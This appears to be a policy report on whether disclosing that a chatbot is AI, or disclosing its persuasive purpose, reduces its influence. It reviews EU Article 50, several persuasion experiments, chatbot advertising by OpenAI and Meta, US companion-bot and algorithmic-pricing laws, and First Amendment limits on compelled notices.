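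## Trials of disclosure: naming the AI against naming its purpose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main disclosure rule for chatbots, has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Several research teams have tested whether this kind of notice makes AI less persuasive, and some have also tested notices about a chatbot's purpose. So far, learning the purpose seems to affect people much more than learning that they are dealing with an AI.

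### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 gives some duties to providers, which develop an AI system or offer it under their own name, and others to deployers.

| Who must act | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | An AI system interacts directly with people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI |
| Provider | An AI system generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin |
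| Deployer | An AI system recognizes emotions or categorizes people from biometric data | Tell people exposed to the system that it is operating |
| Deployer | An AI system produces a deepfake, or text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding and came out 13 days before the obligations began. Under them, providers must clearly tell people that they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction with the system. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and companion chatbots. Providers can omit the notice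 when there is almost no doubt that the system is AI, or when the law authorizes the system's use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The second exception doesn't cover systems that the public can use to report a crime.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to disclose a chatbot's purpose. In the European Commission's view, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are AI and also whom they are acting for. But a companion chatbot with secret instructions to sell subscriptions to lonely users could comply with Article 50 by displaying a clear AI label, though it might still break other laws.

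The rule on emotion recognition is also narrow, covering only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. It would probably cover a commercial version of the headset chatbot that read people's heart rate and pupil size, but not a chatbot that inferred sadness from what someone typed. Article 50 requires deployers to disclose that the system is operating, but not to explain why. A shop could therefore announce that its cameras read customers' emotions without saying that it uses the results to choose a sales pitch, although data protection law may require it to disclose this.

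When the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, it gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but it did not delay the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. Companies that break any of these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

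### One chatbot with three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this approach on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom between 26 and 31 July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each participant rated a policy on a 0–100 scale, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers chose 60 policies on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial of 76,977 people. They also used that trial's most effective instructions, which told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

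The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- **No notice.** Participants saw an ordinary chat window.
- **AI label.** Participants first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. A banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
- **AI label and purpose.** Participants saw the same card with a warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The card also gave the position it would argue for, its method, and part of its instructions word for word, including the order to hide its goal. The banner repeated the warning.

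The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and purpose | 6.3 |

Once the researchers adjusted for the policy and people's initial attitudes, the AI label made a difference of 0.06 points. Adding the AI's purpose to the label reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

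A difference close to zero can mean that a label does nothing, or that a study was too small to find its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used equivalence testing, which checks whether the results rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before collecting data, they set that threshold at 3.7 points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from −1.97 to 2.08 points, well within these limits. The label could still have reduced persuasion by almost 2 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's effect, but probably not by more. It also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

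Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. Fewer people, 79.1%, remembered the notice about the chatbot's purpose. If that notice affected only the people who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

### Why the purpose mattered more

A common explanation comes from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. According to this model, people learn from experience how others try to persuade them, and use that knowledge when they recognize an attempt. For example, a shopper may trust an assistant who praises a coat, but look harder for flaws after learning that the assistant earns a commission.

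A notice should therefore have little effect if people already know what it tells them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr support this idea with earlier work on sponsored Facebook posts. In their own experiment, 98% of the people who saw no notice knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of this group remembered seeing an AI label that wasn't there.

The chatbot's purpose was less obvious. People who read about it scored 0.71 points higher on a 7-point scale of awareness that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing against it more in their heads. In the chat, 15.5% of them used a phrase that openly disagreed, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain why the chatbot persuaded them less.

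These results fit the model but don't prove it. The researchers measured awareness and counterarguing after attitudes, so they can't show that either caused the smaller shift. People who saw no notice were also somewhat aware of the persuasion attempt, scoring about 4.6 out of 7 on average. But they may have noticed it only during the conversation, whereas people in the purpose group knew before the chatbot's first message.

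### The campaign's penalty and the study's limits

The researchers had presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who learned the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a 7-point scale, and were more willing to penalize it, by 0.35 points. The AI label alone had no such effect. A campaign would therefore have a reason to omit its purpose or describe it vaguely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

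It isn't clear which part of the notice people reacted to, because they learned the chatbot's purpose, its method and its instruction to hide the purpose all at once. The instruction to hide the purpose is the most incriminating. A campaign that told its chatbot to be open about its purpose might lose less support, and the chatbot might remain more persuasive. A regulator would need to know which part people reacted to, because a law requiring companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose would probably discourage them from telling it to hide that purpose.

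The study has several other limits:

- **Persuadable issues.** The researchers chose policies on which AI had already changed many minds. The notice about purpose worked on both the more and the less persuadable half of their list, but they did not test subjects on which people rarely move.
- **One model and one style.** The chatbot relied on facts and evidence. A chatbot that used flattery or guilt might produce different results.
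- **Repeated notices.** People saw the notice once. They might ignore it after seeing it every day.
- **Required conversations.** Participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat. Some people might refuse to start a conversation after reading the notice, and this effect could be larger than the one the researchers measured.

### Earlier tests of AI labels

People may need an AI label more for written messages, because they can't easily tell who wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

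The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Messages with the AI label were about 1 point less persuasive than those with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant. Older people, however, responded less to a message they thought AI had written than to one they thought a human had written.

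This result is evidence against the idea that AI labels fail because readers already know that AI wrote the message. Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had. The label must have told many readers something new, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it, yet it made almost no difference. One possible reason is that knowing AI wrote an argument doesn't show readers a flaw in it. Gallegos and colleagues also described the AI as an expert, which may have made the label sound like a recommendation.

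Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar result in conversation. They recruited 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that experts would reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief, and the researchers told some people they were talking to an AI system and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups. Only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected AI, but the result was the same when the researchers left out those who had detected the AI.

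A more recent study found that telling people they are talking to AI can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they thought they were talking to AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom. The researchers had expected the opposite.

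Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when discussing their health, and that they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Excluding 87 people who doubted that their partner was human may also have created some of the difference. If these people were harder to persuade, removing them would make the supposed human look more persuasive. The excluded people had similar initial beliefs to the rest, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

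These studies also differ in what they compared the AI label with. Ballot and colleagues used a false claim that the chatbot was human, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an obvious chatbot. A label may therefore have a larger effect when an account poses as a person, as in the Zurich experiment, than when a chatbot appears on a company's website.

The wider evidence on AI labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. It also describes research in which disclosing AI authorship made little difference to the effect of messages matched to people's personalities. If that result holds up, AI labels would be an especially weak safeguard against this kind of tailored persuasion.

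### A general warning about AI

A regulator might not need to make each company reveal its chatbot's purpose if a standard warning worked just as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

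In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with people, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or took a random side if the person was close to neutral. In the second experiment, some people saw the general warning and others saw a longer version that also revealed which side the chatbot would argue for.

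Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.23 points and the specific one by 3.50. These similar reductions count against the view that people need to know a particular chatbot's aim. But both estimates were imprecise, with confidence intervals from about zero to nearly 7 points, so one warning could be much better than the other.

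Even the general warning discloses much more than an AI label does, because it tells people that someone may be using the chatbot to persuade them. Together with the British experiment, this suggests that a possible hidden motive matters more to people than talking to a machine does.

If the law required every chatbot to carry the same general warning, people couldn't use it to tell a campaign's chatbot from one that helps them with their taxes. They might learn to ignore the warning, or become suspicious of both chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in AI, but each person saw the warning only once, in a study where it was true.

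### Telling people that an advert is tailored to them

None of these notices told people that someone had used their personal data. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a targeting disclosure in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They took real British political adverts from Facebook and had a language model estimate how well the text of each would appeal to people high or low in openness. The researchers already knew each participant's openness from a questionnaire, and showed each one five adverts that didn't match their personality and ten that did.

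Five of the matching adverts appeared under a pop-up, which participants had to close. In the later studies, the pop-up said that the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. Participants then rated how persuasive they found each advert on a 5-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Not matched | Matched, with pop-up | Matched, no pop-up |
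|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The pop-up made a statistically significant difference only in the last study, and only barely. Carrella and colleagues used equivalence tests to conclude that in all three studies its effect was too small to matter. But they treated any effect below 0.126 points as negligible, which was generous given that the whole advantage of a matched advert was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. In the last two studies, a pop-up could have removed most of that advantage and still counted as having no practical effect. The best estimates are that it removed 12% to 37% of the advantage.

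The pop-up also didn't name the advertiser, the trait being targeted or the reason for targeting it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have read the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them. Participants also knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had filled in. They might have objected more if a company had inferred the same traits from their private messages.

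There are other reasons not to dismiss targeting disclosures on this evidence. The researchers tested only one personality trait, and they asked people how persuasive they found the adverts but did not check whether their political views had changed. People can also find an advert well written but decide not to click on it.

### Revealing a profile in conversation

The British chatbot had no psychological profile of the people it talked to, and the American studies of warnings didn't test such a profile either. Carrella and colleagues tested a warning about tailoring, but only on non-interactive adverts. The headset study told people about hidden sensing, but it was too small to be conclusive. The effect of revealing a psychological profile in conversation is therefore still unknown.

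A trial could compare three groups, all of whom would know that they were talking to an AI system and what it wanted them to believe:

| Group | Does the chatbot use a profile? | Does the notice reveal the profile? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |

The difference between groups A and B would show how much more persuasive the profile makes the chatbot, and the difference between B and C would show the effect of disclosing the profile. For example, people in group C might read that the chatbot had inferred from their earlier chats that they worried about money, and that it would choose its arguments accordingly.

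The effect of a notice about personalization is hard to predict. In the largest trial, personalization added only 0.43 points, so a notice that just cancelled this advantage would be almost impossible to tell from one that did nothing. The effect could be far larger if people who learned that a chatbot had studied their worries distrusted everything it wrote. But they might instead take the profile as a sign that the chatbot understood them. A notice before the conversation couldn't list what the chatbot would infer later, so researchers would also need to test updates during the chat.

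### Whether a disclosure should weaken persuasion

Most of these trials measured how much a disclosure reduces persuasion, and by that measure the AI label failed. But according to the European Commission, the label should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and decide how far to trust it. Someone who learns that an argument comes from a machine, considers it and still agrees has made a more informed decision, even though the label didn't change their opinion.

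The European Commission also wants Article 50 to reduce large-scale deception and manipulation, and the lack of an effect is more worrying for that goal. Whether the lack of an effect is a failure depends partly on whether manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues argue, or can also be open.

The smaller shift after people learned the chatbot's purpose can also be read in two ways. Perhaps about half of the chatbot's usual influence depended on people not knowing its purpose, and they were right to discount it once they knew. Or perhaps they became too suspicious of evidence that was just as good as before. The trial can't show which reading is right, because nobody knows how much a reasonable person's views should have shifted.

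Disclosure can also weaken helpful persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments may want to use chatbots to inform people and build public support. In the COVID-19 study, people who knew they were talking to AI gave up less of their belief in a conspiracy theory than those who had been misled. This drawback is real, but it is hardly a good reason to let health authorities present chatbots as people.

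A better test would check whether a notice helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. If an accurate chatbot and a misleading one each shift people's views by 10 points, a notice that cuts both shifts to 5 points has only made people more sceptical. A notice that cuts the accurate chatbot's shift to 9 points and the misleading one's to 2 has improved their judgement. None of these trials made that comparison. Orchinik and Rand came closest, since one of their chatbots used either facts or emotional appeals. They found no significant variation in the effect of the warnings across their comparisons, so there is no sign that people discounted one kind of appeal more than the other.

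Regulators could also measure understanding directly by asking people, after a conversation, who was behind the chatbot and what it was meant to make them believe. Companies would then have less reason to write frightening or bland notices, because neither would help people answer correctly. The test would also work for a chatbot that promotes a good cause, because its deployer could pass without making the chatbot less persuasive.

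## Chatbot advertising and New York's pricing notice in the United States

American companies have begun to connect popular chatbots to advertising, and they mostly decide for themselves what to tell users about it. Some states have passed narrow laws on chatbots, and New York requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A broader duty to disclose persuasion would have to comply with the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech.

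### Adverts in AI assistants

Microsoft has shown adverts in its Bing chatbot, later renamed Copilot, since 2023. Google began testing them in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in 2025. OpenAI began a test in the United States on 9 February 2026, which it announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on ChatGPT's free plan or its cheaper "Go" plan may now see a labelled advert below an answer.

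OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within 200 days of launch. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and adverts were available in 89 countries.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company selects adverts. Its software uses the topic and intent of the current conversation, the content of the advert and the advertiser's targeting choices. If a user has personalization switched on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user, and the adverts that person has clicked on or hidden. When several adverts qualify, their order depends partly on how relevant they are and how much each advertiser has bid.

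OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never the conversations. But what a user tells ChatGPT does influence which adverts they see. A person who complains about sleeping badly may see an advert for mattresses, even though the mattress company never learns who complained.

ChatGPT users can turn off personalization, delete their advertising data or open "About this ad" to learn why they are seeing an advert. They can avoid adverts by paying for a higher plan or accepting lower limits on the free one. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that if users decline personalization, OpenAI relies on the current topic and a few details such as general location and device type.

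Meta gives its users less choice. Since 16 December 2025 it has used conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to select adverts and posts on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta began notifying users on 7 October and that they could opt out only by not using Meta AI. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, according to MacRumors (2025). Meta's personal agent, Muse, launched in September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) without advertising. Amazon has also planned to show adverts during chats with its assistant Alexa+, according to 9to5Mac's report on Meta.

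OpenAI and Meta limit advertising around sensitive subjects in different ways. Meta says that it does not use topics such as health, political views or sexual orientation to target adverts. According to OpenAI's help page, adverts can't appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Its advertising policies add certain conversations about personal hardship or emotional vulnerability. A placement limit keeps adverts away from a painful conversation, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using that conversation to choose an advert the next day. OpenAI also bans political advertising in ChatGPT.

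### From choosing an advert to writing one

When OpenAI launched its adverts, it used conversations for microtargeting. The advertiser wrote the message, and OpenAI's software chose who would see it. In October 2026, OpenAI added "creative enhancements", which let its software change the message as well. *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the software can modify headlines, resize images, translate text and change the web page an advert links to. *ChatGPT Ads, l'AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (Engage, 2026) says it can make these changes in real time to suit the conversation. *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (Southern, 2026) explains that the feature is on by default, though advertisers can opt out.

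Suppose a hotel submits the headline "Rooms in central Lisbon". A user has just told ChatGPT that noise keeps her awake, and the software changes the headline to "Quiet rooms in central Lisbon". This is tailoring, and it may be helpful if the rooms are quiet. It would become profile-tuned persuasion if the software chose the wording because it inferred something about her psychology, such as that she was anxious about travelling alone. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's software does this.

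An explanation of why she saw the advert might not mention that the software had rewritten it for her. Other people would see different headlines, so a copy of the hotel's original advert would no longer show a researcher what customers had read.

OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent a business and that users can chat with after clicking on its advert. OpenAI announced the test on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. In *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, Schwartz (2026) quotes the company as saying that this conversation is labelled, distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers and separate from the user's original chat.

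A Sponsored Agent is much closer than a banner ad to the burger-selling chatbot in the dinner example. Its deployer has something to sell, and it can respond when the customer says the price is too high. The label should make the sponsor and the general aim fairly clear. The agent is separate from the original chat, which limits the information it starts with, but OpenAI invites users to "explain what matters to them", so it can still gather material for a profile during the conversation. Users would need further disclosure to know whether the agent was using an admission of loneliness or debt to choose its next argument.

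### Utah, California and the companion chatbot laws

Utah has gone furthest in restricting how a chatbot company may use what someone has confided. Its law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025, covers systems that hold conversations like those with a therapist and that users could reasonably believe offer therapy. It sets three main limits on how the company makes money from them:

- The company must clearly label an advert in the conversation and disclose any sponsorship or business agreement behind it.
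- The company may not use what a person has typed to decide whether to show them an advert, which product to advertise, or how to present it. The first of these limits has an exception for adverts for the chatbot itself.
- With limited exceptions, the company may not sell or share the person's messages or identifiable health information.

Under the ban on customizing how an advert is presented, a regulator does not have to prove that the tailoring worked or caused harm. If a therapy chatbot used a man's loneliness to decide when to promote its own subscription, the exception might protect the timing of the advert but not wording based on what he had confided. The law does not cover most companion chatbots and general assistants, because they do not present themselves as therapists.

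California passed an older and broader law in 2018. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them to make a sale or influence a vote. A deployer can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. This identity disclosure rule applies narrowly. The accounts in the Zurich experiment were trying to win deltas, not sales or votes, so the law would not have covered them even if every user had lived in California.

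States have passed many more laws since then. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 states with companion chatbot laws, most of which take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI system. Washington also requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human. Most of the laws also require measures to protect children from features that maximize engagement or foster emotional dependency.

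All of these laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that businesses use for purposes such as customer service, so most of them would probably not cover a Sponsored Agent.

California's newest rules deal with advertising more directly, but only for children. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists "advertising and data restrictions" among the state's new requirements for companion chatbots that children can use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on companion chatbots on 10 September 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also describes a bill, sent to Newsom by the legislature, that would require a clear disclosure in adverts that prominently feature an AI-made person. New York passed a similar law in 2025. Under these rules, viewers would learn that an actor in an advert is artificial,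 but not whether an AI system had written the script for them individually.

An adult who confides in an ordinary companion chatbot therefore has a right in some states to be told that it is an AI, but has little protection against a sales pitch based on what they told it.

### New York's eleven-word notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 applies to prices rather than arguments, but it is a useful model because a company's use of personal data is enough to require a notice. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

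New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a notice from any entity that does business in the state, sets the price of a specific good or service using "personalized algorithmic pricing", and presents that price to a consumer in the state using that consumer's personal data (Volokh, 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*). Personal data means any data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. The notice must appear with or near the price, in the same medium, and an average consumer must be able to see and understand it easily.

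The Act exempts insurers and financial institutions that other laws regulate. It also exempts discounts offered to existing subscribers, and ride-hailing companies' use of location data to calculate fares from the distance and duration of a trip. The state's attorney general enforces the Act and can seek up to $1,000 per violation.

The following cases are invented.

| Case | Does the customer see the notice? | Reason |
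|---|---|---|
| An airline raises a fare for everyone as seats sell out | No | The price changes, but not because of personal data |
| A shop's algorithm gives one customer a lower price because she has stopped visiting | Probably | It used her data, even though she benefits |
| A taxi app charges more for a longer journey | No | The exemption for distance and time applies |
| A chatbot charges a man more because it infers that he is lonely | Probably | The inference is about him and affects the price |
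| A chatbot charges everyone $15 but tailors its pitch to his loneliness | No | It personalized the argument, not the price |

An inspector can apply most of the Act from a company's records, mainly by establishing whether an algorithm used a person's data to set the price that person saw. Nobody has to prove that the customer paid too much, misunderstood the offer or would otherwise have refused it, so the Act avoids the hardest parts of the European ban on manipulation. The Act also fixes the wording of the notice, so a company cannot hide its use of personal data in a vague sentence about "improving your experience".

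But the notice gives a customer very little to act on, because it doesn't identify the data or show whether the price is higher or lower than what other people pay. A shopper who sees it next to a $42 jacket can't tell whether the shop offered her a discount or concluded that she could afford more. The disclosure trials did not test price notices, so they give little idea of how shoppers would respond.

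New York's lawmakers tried to go beyond a notice on 4 June 2026 by passing the One Fair Price Act, which would ban companies from setting prices based on data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location. It would still allow loyalty discounts and discounts for groups such as teachers. Godoy (2026) reported in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* that Governor Kathy Hochul was reviewing the bill and that Maryland and Connecticut had already banned the practice. Tissera (2026) reported in *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* that New York City's council passed its own ban in November, despite opposition from companies such as Uber.

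### The retailers' lawsuit

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on 2 July 2025, shortly before the disclosure act took effect. It argued that algorithmic pricing helps customers save money and that the state was forcing shops to display a "misleading and ominous warning" (Konnath, 2025, *Retailers Want New NY Algorithmic Pricing Law Blocked*).

Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October. He reasoned that the notice reasonably serves the state's interest in ensuring that consumers understand how companies set prices, according to *Court rejects retailers' bid to block New York surveillance pricing law* (Dabo, 2025). New York had agreed not to enforce the Act while the case was before him. After the ruling, Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* told businesses that they now had to comply.

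The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York (MLex, *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling*, 2025). The National Retail Federation filed its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) on 7 January, and the New York Attorney General filed the *Brief for Appellee* (2026) on 10 February. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which supports the retailers, lists the case as pending. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and the notice requirement remains in force.

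### When a state may compel a factual notice

American courts treat a legal requirement to say something as a restriction on speech, because freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent. How strong a justification the government needs depends on the speaker and the subject. The main rules for commercial speech come from three Supreme Court cases.

1. **Commercial speech has less protection than most other speech.** A state that restricts truthful advertising for a lawful product must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and is no broader than it needs to be. Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny. It comes from *Central Hudson* (1980).
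2. **A factual notice is easier to justify than a restriction.** In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but left out that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that information. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of an advertiser's own service if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.
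3. **The easier test has limits.** California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap abortions. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and abortion is a controversial subject.

*Zauderer* was about preventing deception, but the Second Circuit has accepted other reasons for requiring a notice. In 2009 it used the easier test to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants must display calorie counts.

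The retailers' appeal depends largely on which test applies to the pricing notice. The notice looks factual, since it describes the shop's own price and appears only when an algorithm has used the customer's data. The retailers' best argument is that the notice can mislead even when it is true, because a customer who receives a discount sees the same capitalized notice as one who pays extra, and may assume that the shop is cheating her.

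WLF, a legal group that supports business freedom, made a similar point to the appeals court. WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) calls the notice "large and ominous" and argues that Rakoff used the wrong test and ignored New York's failure to show that personalized prices harm the public. Evidence of harm matters much more under intermediate scrutiny than under *Zauderer*, which lets a state rely more heavily on common sense.

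The privacy group EPIC supported New York's attorney general in its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026), and EPIC (2026) argued that the First Amendment does not stop a state from requiring businesses to tell people about personalized prices. New York has the better argument on the wording, because each part of the required notice is true whenever the law requires it. But a version that let a shop add "and you received a discount" would be fairer to both sides.

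Two other decisions from 2026 suggest that judges in the region are taking companies' free-speech claims seriously. On 29 September, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law that barred landlords from setting rents based on certain software's recommendations. Devlin (2026) reports in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them, and called her decision a "close call". In August, the Second Circuit had ruled that New York City could not force delivery apps to share customers' data with restaurants, according to Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says*.

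Neither case decides the retailers' appeal, because neither was about telling customers a fact about their own purchases. Devlin considers laws that restrict pricing recommendations, including the One Fair Price Act, the most vulnerable to challenge under Caproni's reasoning. The pricing notice protects consumers less than a ban would, but it is probably easier to defend in court.

If software's price recommendations are speech, a sales chatbot's words probably are too, though courts have not settled whether the output of AI systems in general is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

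### Why political speech gets stronger protection

Courts protect political speech most strongly because voters need to criticize the people in power, who also write the laws. A law that controls the content of political speech usually has to pass strict scrutiny, and few laws do. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to do so.

Election disclosure rules are somewhat easier to defend in court if they tell voters who is paying. In *Citizens United* (2010), best known for letting companies spend money on elections, the Supreme Court also upheld rules that required political adverts to name their sponsors. However, the Court had earlier held in *McIntyre* (1995) that Ohio could not ban a woman from anonymously handing out leaflets against a school tax.

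| What the law does | Usual test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a factual notice about an advertiser's own product | Reasonably related to a public interest, and not unduly burdensome | Calorie counts on menus |
| Restricts truthful commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | The rule on rent recommendations |
| Requires the sponsor of an election advert to identify itself | Closely related to an important public interest | The rules upheld in *Citizens United* |
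| Bans or burdens political speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | California's election deepfake law |

A rule can also fail because it puts the duty on the wrong party. Maryland required websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish details of the political adverts they carried and keep records for inspection. In 2019 a federal appeals court barred the state from enforcing the law against a group of newspapers, partly because it compelled speech from publishers rather than from the campaigns that bought the adverts. The EU imposes a similar duty on publishers, so copying its political advertising rules in the United States would be legally risky.

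### How courts have treated election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert with an AI-made imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California passed two laws on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued. The first law banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive election content with malice, and it required parodies to carry a label. In a video, the label had to be as large as the largest text on the screen, so on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen.

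Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He found that the law restricted speech based on its content and that California had less restrictive ways to protect elections, such as answering false material with true information. He also struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He based that ruling on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

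In 2025, an appeals court rejected an early challenge to Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes without deciding whether the ban violated free speech. It found that one plaintiff, Kohls, had no standing to sue because the law didn't threaten his parodies, and that the other, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for an emergency order.

Some AI labels on political speech could still be constitutional after these cases. California's rule was unusually burdensome and came with a ban. A short line naming the campaign behind a chatbot would resemble the sponsor notices that the Supreme Court has upheld. A state would find it much harder to defend requiring the fuller card that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, which quoted the chatbot's instructions and described its method. A campaign could argue that the state was making it attach a warning to its own arguments.

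### Anonymity, satire and the states' replies

Civil-liberties groups have objected that disclosure laws can affect people they are not meant to cover. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned in 2018 that a broad version of California's draft bot law would threaten anonymous speech. If platforms had to investigate every suspected bot, people accused of being bots might have to reveal their identities to prove they were human. People also use bots for satire, poetry and protest. The legislature responded by removing the platforms' duty and limiting the law to deceptive attempts to sell something or influence a vote.

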